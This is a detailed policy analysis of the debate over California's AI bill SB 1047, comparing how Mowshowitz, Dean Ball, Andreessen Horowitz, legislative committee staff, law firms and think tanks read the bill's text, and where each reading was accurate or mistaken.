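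Mowshowitz presented the definition of full shutdown as plainly limited to copies in the developer's hands. Alexander's guide, the shortest, was the most candid on this point. He thought the wording slightly ambiguous and reported that *Asterisk* had checked the meaning with the senator's office. He also worried that the bill could be excellent or terrible depending on who interpreted it, but he still supported it, partly because he thought it better written than most.

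### Other supporters

Another supporter, writing before the June amendments, took about four hours to read the bill and publish a much shorter assessment. The writer first described how the bill seemed meant to work, assuming reasonable enforcement, and then listed what the wording left open, such as how thorough a developer's tests would have to be. The writer also listed the beliefs their support depended on, including that a developer who had done a reasonable job of testing a harmless model could easily claim the exemption. After the legislature removed the exemption, the writer added a note saying that compliance would now cost more without improving safety, and that they were less certain the bill was good. Mowshowitz gave far more detail, but readers would have found it harder to tell what might change his mind.

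Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who had just finished a two-year leave at OpenAI, spent little time on the bill's text. In *In Support of SB 1047*, published after the Assembly's vote, he summarized the bill in three points: companies spending over $100 million on a model must notify the government and submit a safety plan, whistleblowers get protection, and a company that fails to take reasonable precautions can be sued if catastrophe follows. He left out the audits, the shutdown capability and the cluster rule. He qualified the summary with "unless I'm badly mistaken" and sent readers to Mowshowitz and others for the details. Most of the post is about policy. Aaronson argued, for example, that the fear of a slippery slope would rule out any AI regulation, and that waiting for Congress meant waiting indefinitely.

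The closest reading on Aaronson's page came from his commenters. Aaron Roth, who said he had not read the law, quoted two lines from Mowshowitz's *Guide*, which states that the original developer remains responsible for a model fine-tuned for less than $10 million. He asked whether a company releasing an open model would have to evaluate everything that $9.9 million of fine-tuning could produce. Nick Moran, citing the bill itself, replied that the problem was wider, because the $10 million limit applied only to fine-tuning, and other modifications and combinations with other software had no limit.

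Aaronson defended the duty. He wrote that anyone with a model's parameters can cheaply strip out its safeguards, so a developer who publishes a model that could help start a pandemic should share the blame when someone does this. Moran accepted that case and offered a harder one, in which the developer has removed all virology from the training data and an attacker puts it back at great expense. Under the final text, the developer might well have escaped liability in Moran's case, since it owed only reasonable care and the harm had to follow from something it did. But its safety protocol would still have had to address derivative models, and Moran had noticed that the bill was broader than the *Guide* made it seem. Mowshowitz quoted the definitions of covered model, critical harm and full shutdown, among others, but not that of covered model derivative.

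### Age, advocacy and length

Mowshowitz opened the *Guide* by saying that the bill had probably reached its final form. The Assembly amended it two days later. His text also contained some older wording, because he was copying from a print that showed deletions as crossed-out words, which turned into normal words when pasted. He warned that he might have missed some. Under one clause he quoted, developers would still send revised protocols to the abolished Frontier Model Division, with both the old deadline of 10 business days and the new one of 30 days. His paraphrase has the correct deadline. He also told developers whose tests found no dangerous capabilities that they could verify this and "be on your way". That would have fitted the limited duty exemption, which had been removed from the bill in June.

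Mowshowitz did not claim to be neutral. He accused Andreessen Horowitz and Meta of knowingly spreading false information about the bill, and called it by far the best light-touch bill "we are ever going to get". Whether it counts as light depends partly on how likely one thinks catastrophe is; Dean Ball granted in *SB 1047 is Amended* that it would be among the lightest options if the supporters' premises were true. Mowshowitz relied on legal dictionaries and a long answer from Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, for the meaning of "reasonable care". He noted that Anthropic was behind many of the August amendments. Claude's answer is a fair account of negligence, but a case or a lawyer would have been a better authority.

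The *Guide* is so long that most readers probably relied on the summaries at the top, so mistakes there are more serious. In one summary, Mowshowitz wrote that the Attorney General could fine a developer whose violation caused or materially enabled critical harm, meaning mass casualties or $500 million in damage. The clause he quoted further down is broader and allows a fine for a violation that causes any death, bodily harm, property damage or theft, or that poses an imminent threat to public safety. A developer who read only the summary would have underestimated the risk of a fine after a smaller accident, though anyone who read on to the clause could have caught the mistake.

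## Critics' readings of the text

Mowshowitz wrote his February post partly in answer to Dean Ball, a policy analyst who opposed the bill and had read it before him. The night Ball learned the text was out, he stayed up until one in the morning to read it and write *California's Effort to Strangle AI* for his newsletter, Hyperdimensional. He warned readers that he was not a lawyer and might get legal details wrong, and that his argument assumed open-source AI did more good than harm.

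### Ball's first reading

Ball started with the definition of a covered model. The introduced bill covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and any model that could reasonably be expected to perform about as well on common benchmarks. It also covered a model that fell short on a particular benchmark but had "similar general capability". Ball correctly concluded that a startup could come under the bill by matching a frontier model on a small budget. He had reason to expect this, since new open models were matching GPT-3.5 almost weekly with a small fraction of its parameters. He also asked what general capability had to be similar to, and found no answer in the text. The legislature removed the similarity test in June.

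A developer that could not certify its model as safe had to "implement all covered guidance", which included recommendations from NIST, the state, academic and non-profit experts, and standards bodies. Ball was also right, on a smaller point, that these sources might contradict one another. The final bill required developers only to consider such guidance. Ball couldn't tell whether the bill applied to companies in California or to any model distributed there, and Wiener and Andreessen Horowitz were still arguing about its reach in August.

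Ball's best-known example concerned the positive safety determination, which required a developer to "reasonably exclude the possibility" that its model had a hazardous capability or might come close to having one. Ball asked GPT-4, in broken English, to write as the IT director of a wastewater plant and tell all staff to reset their passwords. GPT-4 produced a polished email, to which a hacker would need to add only a malicious link and a forged sender address. Ball asked how a developer could rule this out for every piece of critical infrastructure, when the result would depend partly on each plant's own security.

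Ball's example does not fit the definition he had quoted a few paragraphs earlier. A capability was hazardous only if the harm would be "significantly more difficult to cause without access to a covered model", and a cyberattack had to do at least $500 million in damage. Ball got his email from GPT-4, which he had said might fall below the bill's threshold. If a model the bill did not cover could write the email, a covered model would not have made the attack significantly easier.

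But his question was a good one even without the email. A company seeking the determination before training had to predict what a model could do, and leave a margin for safety and for later modifications. Ball noted that developers could forecast benchmark scores fairly well, but that specific abilities often appeared unexpectedly during training. The wording he quoted did not specify how much doubt a developer could have and still "reasonably exclude" a danger.

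His opening claims had much less support in the text. He wrote that the bill would apply the precautionary principle to all AI development and effectively outlaw all new open-source models, but the safety duties applied only to covered models. He also treated a wrong certification as a felony and did not mention the civil penalties that the digest of the introduced bill gives as the punishment for violations.

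Ball's shorter versions were less careful. *Dean Ball on the new California AI bill*, an email from Ball that the economics blog Marginal Revolution printed in April, replaced "reasonably exclude" with "guarantee". It also described the bill as concerned with autonomous crime causing "tens of millions in damage", although the bill's figure was $500 million, and it omitted his warning that he was not a lawyer. Ball used the phishing email example again in the *Orange County Register*, and Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, then copied that passage into *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*. By then the example served as evidence that developers might face a perjury investigation, and the trade group's page left out the definition that undercut it.

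### How Ball's case changed

| Ball's objection | February | May | August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap models with similar performance are covered | Prominent | Repeated | Absent; the test had gone |
| A wrong certification is a felony | Prominent | Expanded | Absent; the perjury clause had gone |
| Nobody can rule out misuse | "Reasonably exclude" | Certifying a model "impossible to misuse" | "Reasonable care" and "precise instructions" |
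| The Frontier Model Division has too much power | Fees and new regulations | It could widen the bill's scope | It survives "in all but name" |
| Open-source AI | All new models outlawed | Future models near the frontier outlawed | Challenging or impossible at future frontiers |
| The bill takes on too many subjects | Absent | Absent | New |

Ball published *California Senate Passes SB 1047* after the Senate's vote in May. He made a more limited claim about open source, granting that no current model would be unlawful. He also raised new objections, citing three provisions or documents, none of which showed quite what he said it did.

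Ball wrote that the model jury instructions the Frontier Model Division had to draft were for developers charged with perjury. But the factors the division had to consider included the rigour of a developer's safety protocol, how it compared with other developers' protocols, and whether following it might have avoided a particular harm. Perjury depends on what the person who signed knew, so most of these factors would have been of little use to a jury in a perjury trial. They seem better suited to a civil case about harm. Ball's quotation started at subparagraph (B), so his readers couldn't check his claim against subparagraph (A), which contained the order to write the instructions.

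He also reported that the Senate Appropriations Committee's analysis listed "increased incarceration costs", and took this as a sign that the committee doubted Wiener's description of the perjury clause as narrow. But a fiscal committee estimates what a bill might cost, and any form signed under penalty of perjury could in principle lead to jail time, so the listing is weak evidence of how often anyone expected that to happen.

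The last quotation was about the size threshold. Ball wrote that the Division could change which models were covered, but the provision he quoted required it to "issue guidance" on technical thresholds, which is a weaker power. He would have been right a month later, when the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed letting the Division update the definition from 2027. In July, Wiener presented a more flexible threshold as an advantage of the bill.

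In his August post, *SB 1047 is Amended*, Ball wrote that his primary criticisms had changed little since February. He listed three: the Division would be open to political pressure, the bill required safety standards that did not exist, and its liability rules would make open-source AI very difficult at the frontier. All three build on points in the February post. But the August list omits that post's two most striking claims, about cheap models and felonies, and Ball did not say that amendments had dealt with them.

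Some of Ball's August objections were still about wording. He wrote that critical harm included "providing precise instructions" for a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, and that users could trick nearly any current model into doing this. He left out the clause's high threshold for casualties or damage. He made a better point about compliance statements, which required developers to tell the Attorney General each year how their safety plans might prove insufficient. He expected prosecutors to use those admissions against developers of open models in particular.

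Ball also seems to have changed his mind about comparing developers. In May he cited the comparison of safety protocols as evidence that the bill was vague, because outsiders did not know what the leading companies did. In August he complained that the comparison would be only one factor among several. He preferred what he took to be the proposal of the AI company Anthropic, under which liability would depend largely on whether a company's plan was weaker than its peers'. The amended bill required developers to publish redacted plans, which would have partly answered his complaint from May, but he objected to this too because safety tests might involve classified information.

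The August case rested mostly on policy. Ball began by asking what would have happened to personal computing if a 1984 law had made manufacturers responsible for major harm done with their machines. He called the arguments over thresholds, liability and jury instructions "the bickering, my own included". He mainly argued that governments should act on known facts, and that nobody had yet shown AI to be dangerous enough to justify departing from the freedom software developers had enjoyed. Redrafting the bill could not have met that objection, though Ball said new evidence of danger would change his view.

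### Two readings by practitioners

Jeremy Howard submitted *SB-1047 will stifle open-source AI and decrease safety* to the bill's authors on 29 April, in a personal capacity. He ran the research company Answer.AI, had created a widely used training library and co-written a 2018 paper that introduced the stages of training behind today's language models. He used little of this expertise in the comment. Its main technical idea is that a model is general-purpose software, like a word processor or a web browser, so its creator cannot ensure that nobody uses it for harm. He argued that if the law made creators liable anyway, only large companies with well-funded legal teams would build such tools.

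Howard also argued that open development is safer because it lets more people find faults, whereas concentrating AI in a few companies creates single points of failure. This could be true however a court interpreted the bill, and it is the strongest part of his comment.

Howard's legal reading was weaker. He assumed that the bill would hold developers responsible for harmful use in general, though its definitions covered only catastrophic harm. A word processor would not have met the bill's test of making such harm significantly easier to cause. He counted audits among the costs, but the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection did not propose the audit requirement until June. He ended by listing four provisions by number, on the definition of a covered model, developers' duties, civil penalties and fees, with a one-sentence objection to each. Legislators could use the list to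 find the provisions but not to learn which words to change. Howard did propose regulating high-risk uses instead, in areas such as healthcare and criminal justice. Newsom made a similar point in his September veto message, although there is no sign that he took it from Howard.

Context Fund, a group that opposed the bill, made better use of technical knowledge. Its *Impacts Analysis of California's SB 1047* proposed judging any system of AI supervision by five questions, the first of which was whether the system had "high precision and recall". For a tool that sorts things into categories, precision is the share of flagged items that belong in the category, and recall is the share of items in the category that the tool flags. Applying these terms to the bill makes a general complaint testable with evidence. A size threshold has low precision if most very large models are harmless, and low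 recall if smaller models can also be dangerous. Context Fund raised the recall problem when it noted that the bill ignored threats from less advanced models, but it did not estimate either error.

It was less reliable on government powers. It warned that the bill concentrated power, "even military power", in the Frontier Model Division, but its summary does not explain the word "military". The Division would have reviewed filings, issued guidance and charged fees, and the Attorney General would have brought any lawsuits.

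Context Fund updated its reading in *Analysis of the 7/3 Revision of SB 1047*, which acknowledged the new $100 million threshold but said the revision "does little else". By then the bill had also lost the limited duty exemption and gained an audit requirement. The group objected that the legislature would, in one way or another, approve every member of the new five-member board overseeing the Division. It concluded that a party controlling the legislature would indirectly control California's entire AI industry. That conclusion goes well beyond the board's role, which was to supervise an office that could not itself sue anyone.

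The first analysis also lists many quotations from the bill's opponents. Most are appeals to authority, and one compares the bill to an Ottoman ban on printing presses. Kenneth Stanley, an AI researcher, is one of the few who discuss the bill's wording. He picked out the phrase "before initiating training" and doubted that anyone could do what the bill required before a model existed.

### The letters from Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz

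The startup accelerator Y Combinator made its first public statement on the bill in a June letter. Its head of public policy, Luther Lowe, told the Politico newsletter *‘Little Tech’ brings a big flex to Sacramento* (2024) that the letter had come from founders "in less than 48 hours" and spoke for "Little Tech". ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation* reported that more than 140 companies signed it, including some in healthcare and finance. The newsletter is dated 21 June, one day after a heavily amended version of the bill, so the founders had little chance to study the new text.

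The passages that Wiener quoted in his reply identify provisions by subject, namely perjury, the 10^26 threshold, the kill switch and the treatment of companies outside California. The founders hedged several claims, writing for instance that the kill switch and safety tests "could function as a de facto ban" on open-source development. They also predicted that vague terms would become "fodder for judges". The more than 140 signatures showed legislators that startups were worried, but were not evidence that the founders had read the clauses correctly.

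On 2 August, Jaikumar Ramaswamy, Andreessen Horowitz's chief legal officer, sent Wiener a 14-page letter with 42 footnotes. Ramaswamy first made three general objections: the bill burdened interstate commerce, exceeded the state's territorial power, and duplicated existing criminal law. He then replied to Wiener's July letter in seven sections lettered A to G. He usually gave the section number when he made a claim about the bill, so Wiener's staff could check his reading against the text.

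Wiener had written that amendments to the bill protected open-source developers. In his section on open source, Ramaswamy looked for these protections and found an advisory committee, which could issue guidelines, and a mention of tax credits that the legislature would have to create in a separate bill. He was right that neither gave developers any legal protection. But he was speculating when he claimed that the committee's guidelines could only add to developers' burdens, since guidelines can also reassure a company that it has done enough.

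Other arguments in the letter were weaker. Ramaswamy argued that the bill would expand civil liability, citing a rule that bars negligence suits over purely financial losses that a contract already covers. Most victims of a chemical or biological attack would have physical injuries and no contract with the developer, so the rule would not stop them from suing. It might matter more after a cyberattack that caused only financial losses. Ramaswamy also argued that the bill was unnecessary, citing federal laws against biological weapons and hacking, but those laws punish the attacker and do not require a developer to test anything.

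He did not mention the whistleblower protections. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) reported that the tech giants had also said little about them.

### The Commerce Clause argument

The Commerce Clause of the US Constitution gives Congress power over commerce among the states. Courts have inferred that states may not interfere too much with that commerce, even where Congress has passed no law. This rule is known as the dormant Commerce Clause. Arnold & Porter, in *Restrictions under the Dormant Commerce Clause on State Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), quoted the Supreme Court's description of it as a "further, negative command" within the clause. A state law is most likely to break the rule by favouring local businesses over outsiders. Under the 1970 case *Pike v. Bruce Church*, a law that treats both alike can also fail if its burden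 on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits.

Ramaswamy relied on the *Pike* balancing test. He called the bill's burdens "tremendous" and its benefits to California "essentially nil", and wrote that a majority of the U.S. Supreme Court had recently reaffirmed the test. He was right about the majority. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), six justices, whom he named in a footnote, supported keeping the test, but the businesses challenging the state law in that case lost.

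*Ross*, which concerned California's restrictions on selling pork from closely confined pigs, is a difficult precedent for the firm. The Center for Progressive Reform points out that California produces virtually no pork, so the cost fell almost entirely on farmers in other states, yet the law survived. Much of the cost of SB 1047 would have fallen on companies in California. The majority in *Ross* also called blocking a democratically adopted state law under this doctrine a matter of "extreme delicacy".

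*Legal Issues Raised by the Proposed Executive Order on AI Preemption* (Bullock, 2025) contains the best reply to the balancing argument. Charlie Bullock, of the legal research group LawAI, was writing about later laws such as New York's RAISE Act, but most of his reasoning fits SB 1047. In *Pike*, Arizona wanted cantaloupes grown in the state to be packed there too, and its only interest was the reputation and profit of local growers. The court noted that this was not a safety law, and that it had long accepted local safety regulation. To win, an opponent of an AI safety law would have to persuade a judge that the law's safety benefits were close to nothing. Bullock called this "a policy judgment" and doubted that a federal court would substitute its own for the legislature's.

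The evidence in Ramaswamy's letter did little to show that SB 1047 was meant to favour California companies, and he did not claim that it was. He cited lost technology jobs in San Francisco and San Jose, and companies moving their headquarters or building large new sites in Texas and North Carolina. These are losses for California. A law that drives business to other states may be unwise, but it is hard to present as an attempt to favour local companies. Vanderbilt Law School's *HAL 9000 Among the Several States* likewise treats the main state AI laws as non-discriminatory, while leaving open a challenge based on undue burden.

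Andreessen Horowitz's *The Evidence Gap*, published after the debate over SB 1047, makes a stronger version of the argument. Its example is a disclosure law in one state that burdens an open-source developer in another, whether or not the developer means to offer its products in the first state. SB 1047 contained no territorial limit, so a Texas developer with no customers in California could have made this complaint. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog partly answers it by arguing that courts increasingly recognise modern platforms' ability to adapt their services to each state's rules. But while a company can block Californians from using a chatbot, it cannot as easily confine to California safety duties that apply before training, because it trains each model once for all markets.

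This version depends on a separate rule against regulating conduct in other states, and it is unclear how much of that rule survived *Ross*. A lawyer interviewed in Andreessen Horowitz's *The Dormant Commerce Clause, Explained* said the decision had thrown the rule "a little bit into confusion". A challenge to the whole of SB 1047 would probably have failed. An out-of-state developer would have had a better chance if it had asked a court to block the bill only as it applied to its own work. Because the bill was vetoed, no court considered either challenge.

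### The vagueness argument

In section E of his letter, Ramaswamy argued that the bill was unconstitutionally vague because people could not tell what it forbade or required. He cited two of its definitions. One was the definition of artificial intelligence, which covered a system able to work out from its inputs how to produce "outputs that influence physical or virtual environments". He objected that the bill did not define "outputs", "influence" or "environments", and so might cover ordinary tools.

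Wiener had already answered this criticism in July. He said the definition resembled the one in President Biden's executive order on AI, and that the size thresholds excluded ordinary software no matter how broadly a court might read "outputs". Ramaswamy did not address the thresholds in that section.

Ramaswamy's better example was the July text's requirement that a safety protocol "provide reasonable assurance" that a developer would not produce a model posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The bill defined reasonable assurance only as less than full or practical certainty, so developers knew they did not need certainty but not how much assurance would be enough. Ramaswamy accepted that courts could settle the meaning over time, but argued that companies would hold back in the meantime, during the years when AI was developing fastest.

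This probably didn't make the bill unconstitutional, even in July. Laws often use the word "reasonable", and courts usually accept looser wording in rules backed by civil penalties than in criminal ones. In one case Ramaswamy cited, the Supreme Court warned against leaving police, prosecutors and judges to define crimes, but the only criminal penalty he identified in the bill was for perjury, which required knowing that a statement was false. Amendments printed on 19 August, 17 days after the date of his letter, removed both the perjury clause and "reasonable assurance".

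The practical complaint outlasted the constitutional one. In *California's Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk*, Andrew Ng, a computer scientist and founder of DeepLearning.AI, had argued against the earlier text that reasonableness depends on case law and jury instructions, among other things, so developers can't be sure a future jury will find their current conduct reasonable. The same argument applies to reasonable care. Supporters could reply that every business faces this uncertainty under ordinary negligence law. That is a fair answer for a trucking company, because courts have decided thousands of road accident cases, but no court had yet ruled on how carefully a company must test a frontier model for its ability to help build a weapon.

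In NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024), industry groups also criticised new wording in the bill, which measured training costs by "average market prices of cloud compute". They wrote that large customers negotiate individual prices and discounts, so an average would be difficult or impossible to establish. The complaint is specific and sensible, but it would matter only for a model whose cost was close to the $100 million threshold.

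### Campaigning without clauses

Andreessen Horowitz's public campaign material was much less specific than the August letter. According to Transformer, the firm claimed on its website stopsb1047.com that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI development", and supplied a form letter for Californians to send to their representatives. Ramaswamy also raised Chinese competition early in his letter, citing a newspaper report, but he went on to name the clauses that he thought would slow American companies down. The form letter's warning about China cited no clause, so representatives could not check it against the bill's text and Wiener could not point to a misreading.

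The firm also contradicted itself. In *Lies and deception*, the journalist Garrison Lovely quoted its claim that SB 1047 "requires developers to prove that their models can't possibly be used" for the hazardous capabilities the bill defined. He answered with the bill's own sentence that reasonable assurance "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty". Ramaswamy quoted the same sentence in his letter as an example of vagueness.

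## Committee analyses, law-firm notes and policy-institute commentary

California legislators could learn about SB 1047 from committee analyses as well as from Wiener's letters and his opponents' replies. The analyses described the bill, quoted both sides and often said which side had read it correctly. Most law firms and policy institutes that wrote about the bill published later and passed fewer judgments.

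### How a committee analysis is built

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the analysis for the 2 April hearing, is 38 pages long and covers the 20 March version of the bill. After a digest and an executive summary, staff set out the relevant existing law before listing 19 things the bill would do. The existing law included California's negligence standard, the Civil Code rule that people are responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care. Most of the other pages are "comments", in which staff explained and criticised the bill. Lists of supporters, opponents and related bills come at the end.

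Slater Sharp and Josh Tosney prepared the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), a 36-page analysis for the hearing of 18 June. They reprinted several pages of background from the Senate document and focused their own work on the changes the committee wanted, printing the new wording alongside the old. According to the CalMatters transcript, Wiener accepted the amendments "outlined in the analysis" at the hearing, so the document was part of the negotiation it described.

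The lists of supporters and opponents are less informative than they look. Supporters outnumbered opponents 41 to 9 in April and 39 to 19 in June. In June, two more organisations on each side made their position conditional on amendments. The opponents by then included the California Land Title Association and the Flasher Barricade Association. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic appear on neither list, although some of the trade associations may have spoken for them.

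### The same complaint, before two committees

A coalition of trade associations led by the California Chamber of Commerce told the Senate committee that the bill created a "catch-22" because developers had to show that a model was safe before training it, but could not show this without training it.

California Senate Judiciary Committee staff quoted the argument and rejected it. The bill required developers to "determine whether" they could make a positive safety determination. A developer that could not make one could still train the model if it put safeguards in place and no unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. Staff expected most developers to be in that position. On this reading, the Chamber's article of 5 April overstated the duty by saying that developers would have to make the determination before training, though the article's wording was close to the official description.

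In June the Chamber sent the Assembly committee almost the same paragraph, now about the limited duty exemption. This time staff quoted it to explain why developers were in "an impossible position", and recommended abolishing the exemption.

The Senate staff had read the text more accurately, since a developer could train a model without the exemption. The definition that the Assembly staff struck out also referred to two provisions under which a developer could claim the exemption, and in the March version the second applied after training, when there was a model to test. But the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection also had a better reason for removing the exemption. The bill assumed that models above a certain size were risky, so it made little sense to excuse some of them from every later duty. The exemption would have spared developers work, and the Chamber's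 complaint helped to remove it.

### What else Senate staff took up

The Senate staff agreed with the opposition on other points. The bill's second test for a covered model depended on benchmarks "commonly used" to measure performance, and staff asked who would decide which benchmarks qualified. They called the duty to follow "covered guidance" arguably too vague, and said "reasonable" appeared in so many definitions that the bill was hard to interpret. Wiener promised to keep working on both problems.

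Committee staff were harder on Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group that had called the threats "imagined". They responded by citing the 2023 statement on extinction risk signed by the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and endorsements of the bill from the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. This evidence showed that well-informed people took the risk seriously, but not how likely it was. Staff quoted no researcher who doubted the danger.

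The Future of Life Institute, which supported the bill, wanted it stricter. It asked the committee to drop the $500 million damage threshold, to let the state audit developers or make them hire independent auditors, and to limit private donations to CalCompute. Staff endorsed the idea of audits and shared the worry that industry might capture CalCompute. The Assembly added mandatory audits in June, but the $500 million threshold stayed.

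Staff found one defect that no outside critic they quoted had mentioned. The performance test compared a model with one trained on more than 10^26 operations "in 2024", which fixed the standard at that year's level. As training methods improve, a smaller and cheaper run can match an older, larger one, so a modest model built in 2028 might have equalled a very large 2024 model and come under the bill. Without the phrase, the standard would rise as models improved. According to a footnote on page 3, the phrase had survived an earlier redraft by mistake and Wiener had agreed to delete it. On page 17, however, staff quoted the test with "in 2024" included and didn't mention the footnote. The phrase was gone from the next print, which LegiScan's *CA SB1047* dates to 8 April.

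They also worked with Wiener and others to draft the bill's definition of artificial intelligence, drawing on five existing definitions, including those of the OECD and the European Union. They wanted one definition for the dozens of AI bills then before the legislature. That is why the definition was so broad, which Andreessen Horowitz complained about in August.

In the Senate analysis, staff described the planned model jury instructions as being for lawsuits by people injured by a covered model's hazardous capability. Members could also have used this description to check Dean Ball's claim in May that the instructions were for perjury trials.

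But the analysis was an unreliable guide to the shutdown rule. Staff themselves called it a "kill switch" and described it as stopping a model and all its copies "on all computers and storage devices". Someone who read only that description could reasonably have thought the rule covered every downloaded copy. The 5 June print limited it to machines in the custody or control of the developer or a computing cluster's operator, and earlier versions had also required control, according to Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024).

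### What Assembly staff found

The Assembly staff looked for loopholes in the bill as well as unfairness. The 5 June text excluded any "computing cluster" from the definition of a developer, and the staff asked whether OpenAI could avoid the bill's requirements by buying a cluster and training its next model there. The text also exempted derivative models from most duties and counted an unmodified copy as a derivative, so a company could have trained a model, copied it to other machines and claimed the exemption for the copy. The June amendments closed both loopholes.

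Their most serious finding was about fine-tuning. Under the amended bill, the original developer remained responsible for a model until someone else had fine-tuned it with 3 × 10^25 operations, nearly a third of the computing power required for a model to be covered. Staff compared this with how little training it takes to change a model. OpenAI told customers that a model's behaviour began to change after 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens (fragments of words). GPT-4 had reportedly been trained on 13 trillion tokens, about 65 million times as many. Staff doubted that a developer could guarantee a model's safety across that range.

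The comparison is rough because the figure for GPT-4 came from a leak on Twitter that staff admitted might be unreliable, and because a change in behaviour is very different from a dangerous ability. Still, staff had identified the problem that Aaron Roth later raised on Scott Aaronson's blog. Their remedy was to let the Frontier Model Division change the threshold starting in 2027, which left the original developer responsible in the meantime.

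Some of the other problems staff found were less substantial. The bill required developers to "refrain from" releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. Citing the Merriam-Webster dictionary, staff argued that this might only mean trying not to release one. A court would probably not have read "shall refrain" so loosely, but the clearer prohibition they substituted did no harm.

Staff also worried that the bill would miss a robot that went on a stabbing spree, because it counted only harms that were significantly harder to cause without a covered model, and a person can stab people without one. The example fits poorly with a clause that then required $500 million in damage, though staff added mass casualties to that clause at the same time. They replaced the difficulty test with an exclusion for publicly accessible information and listed its faults, including that the information online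 might have come from another advanced AI.

On its second page, the analysis addresses the public debate over the bill. Staff noted the "misconception" around it and, "to set the record straight", told members that its requirements were not onerous. They added that the bill did not create a licensing regime or ban models above a certain size, and that downloaded open-source models would not contain an "immutable kill switch". Most of this was accurate, and members received it more than three months before Brookings published its fact-check.

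Three of the staff's statements need qualification:

- They wrote that the bill affected only models costing over $100 million to train, but the amended text set no dollar minimum for fine-tuning. At the prices of the time, 3 × 10^25 operations would have cost about $30 million.
- They told members that a covered model would need roughly ten times the computing power of any existing model. A law firm's note in July put Google's Gemini Ultra at an estimated 5 × 10^25 operations, half the threshold.
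- Their summary of the bill gives the open-source advisory committee the power to levy fees and redefine covered models. The full text further on gives both powers to the Frontier Model Division, so this is probably a numbering mistake.

### What law firms told clients

Law firms wrote for companies that wanted to know whether the bill would apply to them. Benesch published an alert before the first hearing that reported the proposed penalties of 10 and 30 per cent of a model's development cost. Orrick's *California Looks to Regulate Cutting-Edge Frontier AI Models* (2024), dated 19 July, warned that the text might change again.

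Foley & Lardner's July note, which contains the estimate for Gemini Ultra, covered the 3 July version of the bill. The firm said that many developers would be unaffected, because useful models can cost less than $100,000 to train, and that models would probably pass the 10^26 mark within a year. Unlike any campaign document, the note also advised that a company near the threshold could improve its training data, since the bill did not count that expense, or fine-tune an existing model instead of building its own. The firm also noted that the ban on risky uses mentioned only commercial and public use, which left it unclear whether the ban covered models kept in-house.

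Foley & Lardner did not mention perjury, although the clause was in the text it described and Y Combinator and Wiener had just argued over it in public. A chief technology officer among the firm's clients would have wanted to know that he might have to sign the certificate under penalty of perjury, whatever he thought of the claim that developers could go to jail for mistakes. The note also described the bill as applying to companies that train or provide models "in California". The text contained no such limit, though Wiener also assumed it did.

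Pillsbury published its note between 17 September, when Newsom spoke about the bill in public, and his deadline of 30 September. It gives the final thresholds, audit date and penalties in useful detail, but it also repeats material from older versions of the bill. It tells developers to keep users away from a model's "hazardous capabilities", a term the legislature had dropped in June, and to make harms traceable to the user, which was part of the March text. It also wrongly describes the Government Operations Agency as a consortium that the bill would establish. The agency already existed, and the consortium was a separate body that would plan CalCompute.

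Bobby Malhotra and Carson Swope, two Winston & Strawn lawyers, wrote *Navigating California's SB 1047* (2024) for The Recorder, a legal newspaper. They cited a subsection for almost every duty and labeled their comments separately, which the campaign's section-by-section summary had not done. In one comment, they said that developers could redact "confidential information" from their published safety protocols, and that heavy use of this exception might defeat the purpose of publishing them. But their summary stops at the audit rules and leaves out the Attorney General's penalties, the incident reports and the rule for computing clusters.

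Malhotra and Swope set out the arguments of "advocates" and "critics" at length, mostly without names, and did not say which were right. They were less careful when giving their own views. They warned that smaller companies might be affected because the costs of AI development, including salaries, add up quickly, but the bill's threshold counted only computing power, as their own summary had said. They also predicted, correctly, more demand for lawyers who could explain such laws, which gave law firms an interest in making the bill look complicated.

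None of these firms repeated the wilder claims about jail or a ban on open-source AI, and none corrected them.

### Three policy institutes

In late August the Future of Life Institute published a three-page FAQ answering nine questions about the 19 August text, the shortest accurate account of the bill then available. It stated plainly, for example, that developers would face no civil penalty without actual harm or an imminent threat, but that a court could still order them to fix an unreasonable risk before a critical harm occurred. It wrongly implied that developers had to send the Attorney General their whole safety protocol, when a redacted copy was enough unless he asked for more. It also described the exclusion for public information in its outdated, wider form. Reporters could not learn from the FAQ that the institute supported the bill or had asked for the audits described in it.

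Kohler (2024) wrote *All Eyes on Sacramento* for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy institute, which published it on 11 September. He summarised the final bill accurately and then presented the views of supporters and opponents, identifying them by name and noting some of their interests. He mentioned, for instance, that the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, a prominent opponent, was reportedly building an AI startup. He reported her warning about the shutdown rule without saying whether it was correct, but a careful reader could compare it with his earlier summary, which says that the rule covered models "controlled by the developer".

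Kohler was most useful on the disagreements that even a correct reading of the bill could not settle. He thought supporters and opponents disagreed about whether frontier models might cause a catastrophe, whether the federal government would act in time if they could, and whether it would be better to regulate misuse.

Brookings, a Washington think tank, published the only one of the three pieces meant to correct errors. Its four headings cover how confident of safety a developer had to be, what perjury means, how far the "kill switch" rule reached and which developers the bill covered. Under each, Brookings quotes named critics, compares their claims with the bill and notes whether an amendment followed. In the better passages, it uses the version of the bill current when the critic wrote. It does this for a letter from Caltech researchers and for Li's claim about the kill switch, which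 it judged "more ambiguous" than a misrepresentation.

Brookings was not always so careful about which version of the bill applied. It faulted Andreessen Horowitz for writing on 2 August that the bill covered fine-tuning "regardless of training costs", but the bill then set its minimum for fine-tuning only in computing operations. The $10 million minimum came later that month. Brookings also wrote that the original bill had defined covered models by computing power alone. That version also included the performance test that Senate staff had criticised, so early warnings about cheap models had a basis.

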